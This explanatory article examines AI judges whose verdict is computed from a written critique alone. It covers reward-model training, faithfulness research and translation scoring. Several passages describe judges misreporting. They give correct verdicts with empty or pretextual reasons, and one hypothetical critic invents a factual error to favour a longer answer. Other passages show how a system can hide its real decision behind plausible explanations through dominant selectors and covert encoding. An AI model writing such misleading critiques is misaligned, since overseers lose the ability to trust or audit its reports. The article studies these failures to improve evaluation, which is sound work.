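# AI judges whose preference verdict is derived from the written critique alone

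## What it means for a judge to decide from its critique alone

An AI judge is a language model that compares two responses to the same request and names the better one. Developers use these judges to rank chatbots and to train other models, where the judge's choices determine which answers the model becomes more likely to give. A judge used in training is called a generative reward model. Most judges write something before they choose. The critique is the text that describes the strengths and faults of the responses, and the verdict is the final choice or the pair of scores that determines it.

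Usually a single model writes both the critique and the verdict, with access to the responses throughout. A critique-only judge splits this work between two components. The first is a model called the critic, which receives the request and the responses and writes the critique. The second receives only the critique and outputs the verdict. It can be a reader, which is a separate language model, or a fixed rule, which is an untrained formula that converts the statements in the critique into a verdict.

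People began using models to judge other models only a few years ago. Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, trace the practice to the cost of human labels, because training a chatbot on human preferences requires people to rank large numbers of response pairs. In 2022 Bai and colleagues replaced part of that labour with a language model that followed a written list of principles, and in 2023 Zheng and colleagues reported that strong models agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as experts agree with each other. The judge prompt printed in *TrustJudge* (2025), a paper on inconsistencies in AI judging, is typical of what followed. It tells the model to compare two answers without regard to their order or length, give a short explanation, and then output A, B or C (for a tie) in square brackets.

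### Two routes to a verdict, and one

Mahan and colleagues give an example in which a user asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. Response A reads "Dolphin and shark." Response B reads "Common ocean animals include sharks, whales, and dolphins." An off-the-shelf judge, Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B, assessed both responses for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, repeatedly remarked that B was more comprehensive, and chose B. After training on preference data, the same model wrote that A lacked depth but that the user had asked for two species and B had named three. It chose A, which Mahan and colleagues count as the correct verdict.

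Write x for the request, yA and yB for the responses, c for the critique and v for the verdict. An ordinary judge is one model π that produces the critique and the verdict together:

(c, v) ~ π( · | x, yA, yB)

Language models write from left to right, so when the critique comes first this breaks into two draws:

c ~ π( · | x, yA, yB), then v ~ π( · | x, yA, yB, c)

The training objective in *Generative Reward Models* has exactly these two terms, one for the reasoning and one for the choice. The second draw is the one to look at. The critique is among the things the verdict depends on, but the request and both responses are there too. A judge of this kind is a full-access judge. The critique-only judge keeps the first draw and changes the second:

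c ~ critic( · | x, yA, yB), then v = h(c)

Here h is the reader or the fixed rule. It may return a probability that A is better instead of a choice, without changing the structure.

When the full-access judge picks its letter after critiquing the ocean answers, "Dolphin and shark." is still in its input. The trained judge's letter may come from the count of species, but it may also come from A's place in the prompt, A's brevity, or some feature of the two answers that the critique never mentions. The critique would look the same in every case. A reader given only the critique, without the request or the answers, can use only what the critique states, which is that the request was for two species, A gave two and B gave three. If the responses were swapped for any other pair while the critique stayed fixed, this reader's verdict could not change, though the full-access judge's could. Hiding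 the answers removes the direct path from yA and yB to v, which bypassed c.

The off-the-shelf critique mentions that A gave two species and B gave more, but it treats the extra species as a merit. A judge that sees only this critique will very likely choose B, because it can't check the responses to correct the error. A judge with full access to the responses could have written the same poor critique and still chosen A. Judges that decide from the critique alone may therefore lose some accuracy, since they can't use anything the critic leaves out.

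The other critique ends by stating that A's response is more suitable, so a reader could copy that sentence and ignore the counting. The formula v = h(c) allows this because it requires only that the verdict be determined by the critique's text, whether or not the part that determined it was a reason.

### What training on verdicts leaves free

The case for making a judge decide from its critique alone starts from how developers train judges. *S2J* (2025), a paper on generative reward models, defines the usual reward as 1 if the verdict matches the reference label and 0 if it does not. Under this definition, the text before the verdict may contain an attempt at the problem, an analysis of the responses "and any other content". In this outcome-only training, the judge produces a critique, but the reward measures only the verdict.

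In GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, the judge produces a group of critiques and verdicts for the same pair of responses. Each output scores 1 if its verdict is correct and 0 if it isn't. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score, divides by a measure of the group's spread, and applies the resulting number to every token of that output. A careful critique and a careless one therefore receive the same number if both reach the correct verdict.

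Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* that judging is unusually prone to correct verdicts reached through faulty reasoning. A comparison has only two possible answers, so a judge that guesses is right half the time, whereas a mathematics problem has so many that a correct answer is good evidence of correct working. In one of their examples, on the causes of the French Revolution, the judge called both responses factually correct and preferred A for its structure. The human annotator also preferred A, but because B contained historical errors, which the judge had missed.

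The reported share of correct verdicts with flawed critiques is 20–30%, although two of the three models singled out are above that range: 26.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2% for a 7-billion-parameter judge trained for the task. "Flawed" here means that another model scored the critique as overlapping too little with what a human annotator wrote. In a check on 49 hand-labelled critiques, that kind of scoring was right in 80–94% of cases, depending on how the overlap was computed. A judge gets no credit for finding a real fault that the annotator missed, so the figures probably overstate how often the critiques are bad, but the overstatement would have to be very large for the problem to disappear.

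The most detailed evidence comes from *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study by Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University. Its benchmark is built from HelpSteer3, a collection of response pairs with expert preferences and written explanations. A language model breaks each human explanation into separate, concrete points and discards generic praise or blame, and the benchmark keeps the cases with three to seven points. The judge under test lists five reasons before its verdict. Another model scores each pairing of a human point with a judge's reason between 0 and 1, giving 0 if the point is missing, contradicted or stated only in general terms. Each reason may match at most one human point, so a broad remark can't be counted more than once. The judge's rationale consistency is the highest total score any such matching can reach, divided by the number of human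 points and averaged over cases.

One case involves advertising copy for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The human expert preferred B because A omitted the product's name, used hashtags and broke the limit, though the expert also noted that B left out the idea of playing in advance. Two OpenAI models, o3 and the smaller o3-mini, also picked B. The critique from o3 covered the lengths, the missing name and B's omission, matching three of the expert's four points. The critique from o3-mini praised B for its emoji and for labelling its ads "Under 100 Characters", and matched none. Across the benchmark, the two models had similar accuracy, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. None of the 19 models tested scored much above 0.4 on rationale consistency.

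Wang and colleagues then trained judges in two ways that differed only in the reward. The untrained model's rationale consistency was 25%. It fell to 21% with outcome-only training and rose to 37% with their own reward, which multiplies the verdict score by a score for matching the human reasons, with extra weight on placing the important ones early. The paper's headline rise from 25% to 37% is measured from the untrained model; the gap between the two trained judges is 16 points. Accuracy on the training comparisons rose almost identically under both rewards, so it would not have revealed the difference in consistency.

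Outcome-only training changed the kind of reasons the judge gave. Before training, 94% of its reasons cited specific evidence, such as the location of an error. Afterwards, 45% did. The rest were professional-sounding complaints that didn't locate the problem ("the code has a logical error") or generic remarks about detail and style. The study's explanation, which fits the data well, is that checking evidence takes effort and the reward is no higher for doing it.

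The 37% should be discounted somewhat, because the training rewarded something very close to the measure, on the same kind of data. On a separate creative-writing set with different annotators, the gain over the untrained model shrank to 1.4 points, from 23.9% to 25.3%. The damage from outcome-only training persisted in full, with the score falling to 16.8%. Some evidence suggests that the difference between the judges also matters downstream. When each judge served as the reward for training a chatbot, the chatbot trained on the reason-matching judge scored 69% on creative writing, against 62% for the one trained on the other judge. On hard general prompts, the difference was about two points and the error bars overlapped. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) likewise found that in visual reasoning, a different task from judging, outcome-only reward improved final answers but made the reasoning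 less reliable.

The study calls a right verdict with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". That term ordinarily refers to a model that behaves well in training to protect other goals, and the experiments don't show this behavior. Rationale consistency also doesn't measure whether the listed reasons produced the verdict. A judge could match all four points in the advertising case and still have picked B for its formatting.

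### Verdicts that contradict their own explanations

The same experiments give more direct evidence that a judge's verdict can disagree with its critique. When Wang and colleagues rewarded good reasons alone, the judge began to give verdicts that did not follow from its own reasoning. When they added the two scores instead of multiplying them, reasons and verdict disagreed in 16.5% of cases, against 0.9% with multiplication. Better critiques did not ensure that the verdict followed from them, because the judge could still draw on the responses directly when giving its verdict.

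Two audits look for such disagreements in judges as people actually use them. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) asked five models to decide whether code met a requirement. They used over 1,400 items, with one correct and one buggy solution for each of more than 700 programming tasks. Two of the three prompts also asked for an explanation, and GPT-4o then checked whether each explanation supported its verdict, with instructions to ignore whether the verdict was correct. It found 61 contradictions for GPT-4o itself, 98 for Llama 3.1 8B, 147 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 158 for Mistral Small. Jin and Chen don't report rates, but if every item went through both explanation prompts, these counts are roughly 2–6% of outputs.

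In 93% of GPT-4o's contradictions, the model rejected code that its explanation described as fine, while in 88% of Gemini's, it accepted code that its explanation described as faulty. A developer who reads the explanation and a pipeline that uses the verdict would then act on opposite findings. These prompts asked for the verdict first, so the explanations failed to support a verdict the model had already given.

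An explanation can support its verdict and still misdiagnose the fault, so agreement between the two is a low standard. When the models correctly rejected buggy code, their explanations identified the symptom (such as wrong output) in 91–100% of cases, depending on model and benchmark, but the type of bug in only 38–75%.

The other audit concerns rubric grading, in which a judge marks one response against a list of criteria. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, collected judgements on medical and scientific questions and had a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, decide whether each critique supported its true-or-false verdict. They count a critique too vague to justify its verdict as a failure, whereas Jin and Chen's code-review audit labels such critiques "unclear" and counts them separately from contradictions. The consistency rates they chart for medical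 questions include 93.2% and 85.2%, so about one critique in fifteen failed in the first case and one in seven in the second. Asking the judge to mark all criteria in a single call made consistency much worse for the smaller of their two judges, a 3-billion-parameter model, and had mixed effects on the larger.

In Zhang and colleagues' tests, judges that gave the verdict before the critique were more consistent in seven of eight settings, and models trained on their verdicts did best in 12 of 16. This result is awkward for anyone who wants critiques to govern verdicts. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge's inaccurate critique can make its verdict worse. But a critique written after the verdict will tend to fit it, so high consistency does not show that the critique decided the verdict. *The Stability Trap* (2026) reports that judges checking whether responses followed instructions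 repeated their verdicts more than 99% of the time, while their stated reasoning was far less stable. This is suggestive at most, because several good reasons may exist for one verdict, but it is what one would expect if the verdict did not depend on the reasons given.

### Grading, checking or deriving

One way developers have tried to fix this is to grade the critique's content during training, as the Qwen team does with its matched reasons. In the French Revolution study by Wang and colleagues, the judge also earns a bonus when its critique overlaps with the human one, but only if its verdict is right. Another model learns to predict that bonus where no human critique exists, which reduces the work for annotators. Grading improves the critiques judges write, but it requires some human explanations, and the verdict can still draw on the responses directly.

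Another option is to leave the judge unchanged and check its output afterwards, as the two audits do. This catches open contradictions but relies on another model to spot them. It cannot catch the o3-mini pattern, in which the reasons support the verdict but are poor reasons. It also cannot distinguish a critique that led to the verdict from one written to match it.

When a judge's verdict is derived from its critique alone, going from critique to verdict is a separate step that anyone can rerun. They can delete a sentence from the critique, run the step again, and see whether the verdict changes. The critic may still write false things about the responses, and the reader may still misread the critique.

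## What the design guarantees and what it does not

Researchers in text classification built two-part systems of this kind years before anyone used language models as judges. The explanations in those systems were words copied from the input, which is a simpler case than a written critique. The researchers argued at length over what separating the two parts proves.

### Explaining a classifier by restricting what it sees

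*Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) describes a system with two neural networks. The generator selects a few words from a text, and the encoder predicts a rating from those words alone. The main test used beer reviews whose writers had given separate star ratings for look, smell and other qualities. If the system predicts five stars for look, the selected words should show why, for example "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color".

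The training data contained ratings but no markings of which words mattered. The two networks trained together to lower a single cost:

cost = (predicted rating − true rating)² + λ₁ × (words selected) + λ₂ × (switches between selected and unselected words)

The first term favours selections from which the encoder can predict the rating. The other two, weighted by the constants λ₁ and λ₂, favour short selections and unbroken phrases. For the beer's appearance, 96% of the selected words were in sentences that human annotators had marked as describing it, compared with 81% for a method that selected words by the weight a network gave them.

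Training the generator and encoder together was difficult. Each word is either selected or not, so the encoder's error gives the generator no direct gradient, and Lei and colleagues had to estimate one by sampling selections. In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) reran a version of the system on film-review sentences, and its score ranged from 0.47 to 0.84 across five random seeds. The system also tended to select the whole text or nothing.

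Their alternative, FRESH, has three modules. A support model learns to predict the label from the whole text, but FRESH uses it only to score how much each word mattered. An extractor turns those scores into a snippet by taking either the highest-scoring words or the highest-scoring unbroken span of a set length. Finally, a separate classifier learns the task with only the snippets as input.

An explanation is faithful, in Jain and colleagues' sense, if it reflects the information the model actually used. Highlighting words in an ordinary classifier's input doesn't achieve this. The network's internal representation of each word mixes in information from all the others, so a highlighted word may stand in for something elsewhere in the text. FRESH's classifier builds its representations from the snippet alone, so any information it used from the text came from the snippet. This holds even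 if the support model's scores don't accurately reflect how that model works, because only the classifier's output is used as the prediction.

Training the modules separately adds a further safeguard because the classifier's errors never reach the extractor, so the two cannot adapt to each other. *What to Learn, and How* (Carton, Kanoria and Tan, 2021) warns that when the modules train together, information about the label can leak between them by routes other than the meaning of the selected words. But the claim that the classifier used only the snippet depends only on what the classifier receives, so it also holds for Lei and colleagues' encoder.

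Jain and colleagues measured performance by macro F1, the average across classes of a score that balances missed cases against false alarms. All the systems below used BERT-type language models, which are tiny by present standards, so the figures are outdated.

| Task | Share of text kept | Full text | Best FRESH variant | Best jointly trained variant (2016 design) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (sentiment of film-review sentences) | 20% | .90 | .81 | .74 |
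| AGNews (topic of news items) | 20% | .94 | .91 | .92 |
| Evidence Inference (findings of clinical trials) | 10% | .73 | .68 | .53 |
| Movies (sentiment of whole film reviews) | 30% | .95 | .94 | .87 |
| MultiRC (whether an answer about a passage is true) | 20% | .68 | .67 | .64 |

The classifier's performance dropped most on SST, where the average text has 17 words and a fifth of that is only three or four words. It barely dropped on the long film reviews. The FRESH column reports the best of four variants on each task, which slightly overstates FRESH's performance.

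Jain and colleagues also tested people in place of the classifier. They took 100 test items from Movies and 100 from MultiRC, showed each snippet to three crowd workers and asked for the label. The workers' majority answer was right on 92% of film reviews and 69% of MultiRC items with unbroken FRESH snippets, 99% and 87% with passages chosen by human annotators, and 84% and 65% with random spans of the same length. Random spans were enough for most of the accuracy that workers reached with FRESH snippets, so that accuracy is weak evidence of how well the extractor chose.

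### Where the argument breaks

Carried over to judges, the case for the design runs as follows.

1. The reader received only the critique.
2. So the critique determined the verdict.
3. So the critique explains the judgment.

The reader that gives the verdict sees only the critique, because the system's builder withholds the request and the responses. The critique therefore determines the verdict, or the verdict's probability if the reader chooses at random between close options. This property is causal sufficiency, meaning that the responses can affect the verdict only through the critique. Researchers who train question-answering models under the same restriction call the approach Markovian.

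The third statement doesn't follow, because "the judgment" has changed its meaning along the way. In the second statement, the thing determined is the reader's output for a given critique. What a user wants explained is why the system, given these two responses, preferred one of them. In the notation used earlier, with h(v | c) for the probability that the reader returns verdict v on critique c, that is

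P(v | x, yA, yB) = Σ_c critic(c | x, yA, yB) · h(v | c)

where the sum runs over every critique the critic might have written. Hiding the responses from the reader constrains h. It places no constraint on the critic, which saw everything and may have chosen its words for any reason.

Jain and colleagues concede that their own method "cannot readily say why this specific rationale was selected in the first place" and that they don't clearly understand how the classifier uses the rationale. Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020), in *Why do you think that?*, raise a similar doubt about a model that classifies from one selected sentence, since knowing the sentence doesn't reveal which part of it mattered. Rerunning the reader on an edited text can help show how it uses the text, but gives no information about the critic.

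Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) state the objection most fully in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*. Their example is a review that calls a film about the history of Iran interesting but is "disappointed that it's so short". Suppose that in the training data the word "Iran" goes with negative reviews more reliably than "disappointed" does, and that the selector has also learned to imitate the words people highlight. The selector then chooses a negative label because of "Iran" but passes "disappointed" to the classifier, because people don't highlight "Iran" as a reason for disliking a film. It passes on that word only when it has already chosen a negative label, so the classifier can reliably predict the label from it.

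Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" flips the system's label to positive, although "Iran" does not appear in the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a dominant selector. The system does select and then predict, as advertised, but a hidden prediction comes before both steps. In FRESH, this earlier prediction is explicit, because the support model learns the labels from the full text before any words are scored.

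Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, show how to build a dominant selector on purpose. Train an ordinary opaque classifier on whole texts. Have a selector pick the three most positive words when that classifier's output is positive and the three most negative when it is negative, and train a second classifier to recover the label from those words. Then train one network to imitate the opaque classifier and the selector together. The finished system looks like an innocent selector followed by an innocent classifier, and its selections look sensible, but the opaque classifier has made every decision. (In a cruder version, the selector picks one word for positive and two for negative, which is covert encoding.)

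Zheng and colleagues then tested whether people can understand real selectors, using two trained on film-review sentences. They replaced single words with near-synonyms, such as "story" with "narrative", and kept the cases where the predicted label stayed the same. One selector changed its choice of words in about a third of these cases and the other in just under a quarter. For the less stable selector, over 70% of the changes fell on words other than the one replaced. Graduate students trained in machine learning studied ten examples and then tried to match selections to the selectors that produced them. They got 45 of 80 right, which the researchers put at about the level of guessing. The results show that people could not tell from the selected words why the system had selected them, which is what step three requires. They do not show that the selectors were hiding a decision.

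### From quoting to writing

An extract contains only words from the input, but it can still mislead by omission, even when a person chose it honestly. Carton and colleagues took a classifier trained on full MultiRC passages and gave it only the sentences that annotators had marked as evidence. Its accuracy rose from 68% to 74%. But in roughly 7% of all cases, it answered wrongly from a true and relevant extract when it would have answered correctly from the full passage. These cases made up 27% of its errors on the extracts.

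Free text has no such tie to the input. *FRAME* (2022), a study of metrics for written explanations, notes that it can have "arbitrary content, style, and length". Designers accept this freedom because many reasons can't be expressed by quoting the input. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) gives the example of a woman standing behind a laughing child in a swing. It doesn't follow that a young mother is playing with her daughter, because the woman may not be a mother and the child may not be a daughter, but the text contains no statement of that reason to highlight. Comparisons between responses need free text even more. In the advertising case, one of the expert's complaints was that response A omitted the product's name, which can't be shown by quoting A.

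A written explanation may also rely on information the reader doesn't have. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested models that saw a human-written explanation and, for multiple-choice questions, the answer options, but not the question. On the hardest set these models scored 69%, against 81% for models that also saw the question. The gap was one point on the set that includes the swing example, probably because the annotators were told to write self-contained explanations, and a critic could be told to do the same.

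The more serious change is that a critic can make false claims. An extract is always grounded, since whatever it attributes to the input is there, but a critique's groundedness has to be established separately because causal sufficiency does not guarantee it.

### An error that isn't there

Suppose a user asks when the Eiffel Tower opened. Response A gives the right year, 1889, in a paragraph about the tower's construction. Response B is "It opened in 1889." The critic, which learned in training to favour longer responses, writes, "Response A gives the correct year, 1889. Response B gives 1899, which is wrong." The reader sees only these two sentences and chooses A.

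The critique is causally sufficient. The reader saw nothing else, and deleting the critique's second sentence and rerunning the reader removes A's advantage. The reader also made no mistake, since A is better on that evidence. But the critique isn't grounded, because B doesn't contain the year 1899. It also isn't a faithful explanation of what the system did, because length decided the verdict and the critique doesn't mention length. Someone could confirm this by padding B with history and cutting A to one sentence. The system would then prefer B, and the critique would presumably place the invented error in A.

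Groundedness and faithfulness both fail in this example, but either can fail without the other. If the critic had misread 1889 as 1899 and marked B down for that, the critique would report the real cause of the verdict but be false about B. If B did contain the wrong year, but the critic would have faulted any short response, the critique would be true but still a pretext. If the critic wrote "A is longer, which I count in its favour", the critique would be both grounded and faithful, but the verdict would still rest on a bad standard. In all these cases, the reader has only the critique and follows it.

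Judges do make errors like the one in this example. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, lists misdescribed responses and fabricated flaws among known failures. Length can also sway judges. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested seven judges on pairs in which one answer contained a planted error, then padded the faulty answer to about twice its length. On a hard subset, the best and worst judges differed by 74 points in how often they chose correctly both with and without the padding. That gap overstates the effect of length, because some judges missed the error even without padding and the subset contains only items that at least one judge got wrong. Neither paper measures how often a preference for length leads a judge to invent an error.

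Li and colleagues also found correct verdicts whose explanations gave no real reason. Another model checked explanations only for correct verdicts on the hard subset, deciding whether each identified the relevant error or merely restated the choice. Gemini 2.5 Pro's explanations identified the error in 83% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash's in 44%. These were full-access judges writing brief explanations, so the failures didn't affect the verdicts. In a critique-only judge, the reader could copy the verdict from such a restatement, as it could from the closing sentence of the ocean critique.

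### Whether the critic has decided before it writes

A critic could make its decision before it writes the critique, just as a dominant selector decides before it selects anything. Wiegreffe and colleagues think a model that writes explanations can hardly avoid this, because to explain an answer it "will first need to implicitly predict a label". They found some support for this in small models from 2020. A reader could recover the correct answer more often from explanations by models trained to produce both an answer and an explanation than from those by models trained on explanations alone, with a gain of about eight points on the commonsense questions.

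More recent evidence comes from experiments that tamper with a model's reasoning. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly in several written steps. They altered one step, for instance by changing a number or confidently asserting a wrong option, removed everything after it, and had the model continue from there. They counted an error propagation when the model followed the altered step to a wrong answer. If it still reached the right answer, the altered step had not controlled the outcome.

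With Google's Gemma-2-9B, errors in the written steps carried through to the answer in 3.9% of continuations on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The rate was 22% on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, and 41% on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The model's ordinary accuracy fell in the same order, from 87% to 75% to 58%, so the written steps constrained the answer more on tasks where the model was less accurate. The trend isn't explained by the kind of alteration, which differed between GSM8K and the other two sets. Changed numbers led to wrong answers in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K and 64.5% on BBH's multi-step arithmetic. Within MMLU, where the format and the alterations were the same throughout, rates ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for global facts.

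The BBH figure is probably too high. Two people labelled a random sample of the continuations and found error propagation in 24% of the BBH cases, compared with 44% under the study's own labels. Their figures for MMLU and GSM8K were 15% and 0%, which keeps the order the same but makes the gap between MMLU and BBH much smaller. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same order at higher rates. A DeepSeek model trained specifically for reasoning showed a different order, with errors propagating less often on MMLU than on GSM8K, and in only 17% of cases on BBH. All three models have fewer than ten billion parameters, and none of the tasks involved comparing responses.

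If the pattern carries over to judging, a critic's preference on an easy pair is probably fixed before it starts writing, and writing the critique doesn't change it. On a hard pair, the critic's early sentences would help produce its later ones, so writing the critique would affect the judgment, but an early mistake would also be more dangerous. In Jia and Mu's tests, an alteration a quarter of the way through the reasoning propagated in 33.5% of cases, compared with 22.5% for one three-quarters of the way through. For example, a critic that misreads a date in its first line may base the rest of the critique on that error.

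Gemma could ignore a corrupted step because it could still see the question. A reader that sees only the critique can't do this, but the critic can, because it has access to the responses throughout. Jia and Mu say that they test whether the text affects the answer, not whether it reports the computation behind the answer. A model that ignores an altered step may still have solved the problem internally the way its original steps described.

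*The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) reports that judges that opened with the letter of their preferred response and then explained it switched to the other letter in at most 5.5% of pairs, so writing rarely changed a choice they had already stated. But three judges from Alibaba's Qwen3 family didn't open with a letter on 12–49% of pairs. When Villuri and colleagues forced an early choice on such pairs, it mostly depended on position, since swapping the order of the responses reversed it 90% of the time. After the judges had written their explanations, swapping reversed the choice 47.5% of the time. On those pairs, the first token reflected very little judgment of the responses, and writing changed the result. The model could still have made a decision internally that its first token didn't show.

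A judge can decide before writing its critique and still explain the verdict accurately, just as a teacher can spot a wrong date at a glance, mark it down, and then note the error in the margin. The problem in the Iran and Eiffel Tower examples is that the text omits the factor behind the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg's proposal openly has the model decide first, by classifying the full text. A selector then finds a passage from which the same model reaches the same label, and the user sees that passage as supporting evidence rather than as the cause. The equivalent for judges would be a full-access judge plus a test that its critique leads a reader to the same verdict. This loses no accuracy, since the verdict comes from the full responses. But the verdict no longer depends on the critique, so a preference for length could influence it even if the critique didn't mention length.

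### What can be checked

That last consequence supports the best reply to the whole objection. Defenders of the design can grant that the critique may not give the critic's real reason, and reply that a false written reason is easier to deal with than an unwritten real one. In the Eiffel Tower case, the verdict depends on one short, specific sentence in the critique, and anyone who opens response B will see the year 1889 and know that the sentence is false.

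A full-access judge can be influenced by something its explanation doesn't mention. *The Silent Judge* (2025) describes tests in which judges saw responses with irrelevant labels, such as a date of 2025 or 1950. The judges consistently favoured responses with the recent date, but their explanations didn't mention it. Such an explanation could be entirely true, so checking it against the responses wouldn't reveal the bias. In a critique-only judge, the date can affect the verdict only by changing what the critic writes. The critic might mention the date, which would make the bias visible, or write something else that sways the verdict, which a person could still inspect.

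Comparing the critique with the responses sentence by sentence works well for catching invented errors, provided somebody does it, but it won't expose a critique that misleads only by omission. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a long, mixed review of a book holder, from which an imaginary selector passes on only the word "nice". The reviewer did write that the book holder was nice. A critic that favours length can do the same thing by listing only the long response's real merits and the short one's real faults. To catch this, the checker has to look for what is missing, which means judging the responses again.

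Vague criticism is another problem, because a remark like "Response B lacks depth" may sway the reader even though no passage in B could refute it. Outcome-only training pushed the Qwen team's judge towards such remarks. A critic trained the same way would leave a checker much less to verify, even though the reader's verdict would still depend only on the critique.

Pretexts are even harder to detect, because a real fault in a short response supports the verdict regardless of why the critic looked for it. A user may reasonably not care about this for a single pair, but across thousands of pairs, a critic that searches short responses for errors and reads long ones generously will bias the results toward long responses, even if each critique is accurate. Detecting this bias requires an experiment that varies the length of the responses while keeping their content fixed, then compares the faults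 the critic reports.

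## Verdicts computed from the critique by a fixed rule

A fixed rule needs a critique that contains something to count. Translation evaluation has produced such critiques the longest, first from people and more recently from language models. Its systems score one translation at a time, so a preference between two comes from comparing their scores.

### Scoring a translation from its errors

Professional annotators often use a scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). They highlight each faulty stretch of a translation, give it a category such as mistranslation or punctuation, and label it major or minor. A formula, rather than the annotator, then computes the overall score. It adds 5 penalty points for most major errors, 1 for most minor ones, 0.1 for a minor punctuation error, and 25 for a passage too garbled to separate into errors.

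In *The Devil is in the Errors*, Fernandes, Deutsch and colleagues (2023) used Google's PaLM-2 models in place of human annotators. Their prompt, AutoMQM, contains the source text, the translation and a few worked examples, and asks for a list of errors with severities and categories. A program computes the score from this list, so the prompt doesn't ask for one. Without the worked examples, the models tended to produce lists that were uninformative or hard to parse.

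*Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Lu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) uses two queries to score a translation. The model lists the major and minor errors in the first and counts them in the second. The score starts at zero and drops by one point for each minor error. Each major error lowers it by a weight chosen separately for each model. Replacing the second query with a simple text-matching pattern means that a fixed rule computes the score from the error list. This replacement made little difference. With GPT-3.5, accuracy at ranking translation systems fell from 91.2% to 90.1%, and accuracy on individual passages hardly changed.

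Lu, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *MQM-APE*, add a filter before the sum. For each listed error, the model corrects the translation, for instance by changing "Jerry" to "Mike" where the source names Mike. It then compares the corrected version with the original, twice to offset any bias towards one position, and drops the error if the correction brought no improvement. The remaining errors give the score:

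score = max(−25, −25 × critical − 5 × major − 1 × minor)

A single critical error, such as leaving the text untranslated, lowers the score to its minimum of −25. The filter made seven of eight open models more accurate at ranking translation systems and left the other's accuracy unchanged. On individual passages, the gains were between 0.2 and 1.5 points. The filter needs the source and the translation as input, so it belongs with the critic. The score depends on the critique alone only if the filtered list counts as the critique.

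InstructScore and TIGERScore, two models trained as evaluators, score written error reports in a similar way. Fernandes and colleagues describe InstructScore as a 7-billion-parameter model that learned from GPT-4 to label each error and explain it.

### A verdict that turns on one label

Suppose a critic finds one major and two minor errors in response A, and six minor errors in response B. At 5 points off per major error and 1 per minor error, A scores −7 and B scores −6, so B wins. If the critic had labeled A's major error as minor, A would have scored −3 and won.

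This verdict is very transparent, because anyone can redo the sum, find the label that decided it and dispute that label. But the critic chose the label, and a severity label is harder to refute than an invented error. The critic in the Eiffel Tower example had to misreport a date to produce its chosen winner. With the list above, a critic could do the same by labeling a real error major.

Published instructions differ on which errors are major and which are minor. The AutoMQM prompt counts grammatical errors as major. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) gives incorrect grammar as an example of a minor error and reserves major for faults such as a changed meaning. If A's disputed error is a wrong verb ending, B wins under the first definition and A wins under the second.

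People and models also apply the labels inconsistently. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) compared error lists from four models with lists from human annotators, using F1 scores, where 1 means perfect agreement. On a 2023 test set, pairs of human annotators scored 0.51 for marking overlapping stretches of text, 0.45 for major errors alone and 0.33 for minor errors. The models' agreement with the humans was 0.31–0.43 on major errors and 0.12–0.17 on minor ones. As translation systems improve, minor errors account for more of the difference between them, so a formula's verdict increasingly depends on the labels that models get wrong most often.

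The weights matter less on average than one might expect. In the error-analysis study by Lu and colleagues, accuracy dropped when a major error counted for less than three minor ones, but hardly changed once a major error counted for five or more. Zhan, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Translation Evaluators?*, replaced the usual penalties with 3, 2 and 1 for critical, major and minor errors, and agreement with human scores shifted only modestly. They suggest that rankings stay fairly stable as long as the penalties keep the same order. That holds for averages over thousands of passages, but the choice between two defensible formulas can still decide the verdict on a single pair. Under the 3-2-1 weights, A in the example above scores −4 against B's −6 and wins without any relabelling, whereas the two responses tie if the penalty for a major error is 4.

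### Computed scores against direct scores

Both 2023 studies compared computed scores with scores the same model gave when asked for them directly. They used data from WMT, an annual machine-translation conference that also tests evaluation methods. System accuracy is the share of pairs of translation systems that the scores rank in the same order as expert MQM annotation does. Passage accuracy is the equivalent measure for different translations of one passage, but it also gives credit for correctly predicted ties, so guessing would achieve about 33%. The models below saw no reference translation, which is the normal situation for a preference judge. Each cell gives the accuracy of direct scores, then of computed scores.

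| Model | Study | Systems | English–German passages | Chinese–English passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM-2 Bison | AutoMQM | 84.0 → 87.6 | 57.0 → 55.2 | 48.6 → 48.0 |
| PaLM-2 Unicorn | AutoMQM | 80.5 → 83.4 | 56.1 → 56.4 | 48.3 → 50.2 |
| Llama 2 70B | Error analysis | 72.6 → 85.8 | 54.1 → 55.0 | 45.0 → 49.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Error analysis | 74.1 → 82.5 | 54.8 → 54.1 | 46.2 → 48.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | Error analysis | 86.9 → 89.4 | 54.7 → 55.7 | 47.6 → 48.8 |

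Computed scores ranked systems better for every model here, sometimes by a wide margin. The gains on passages were smaller and not universal, and passages are the closer analogue of choosing between two responses. (Unicorn's improvement looks larger by correlation, which also reflects how far apart the scores are. On Chinese–English passages it rose from 0.25 to 0.43.)

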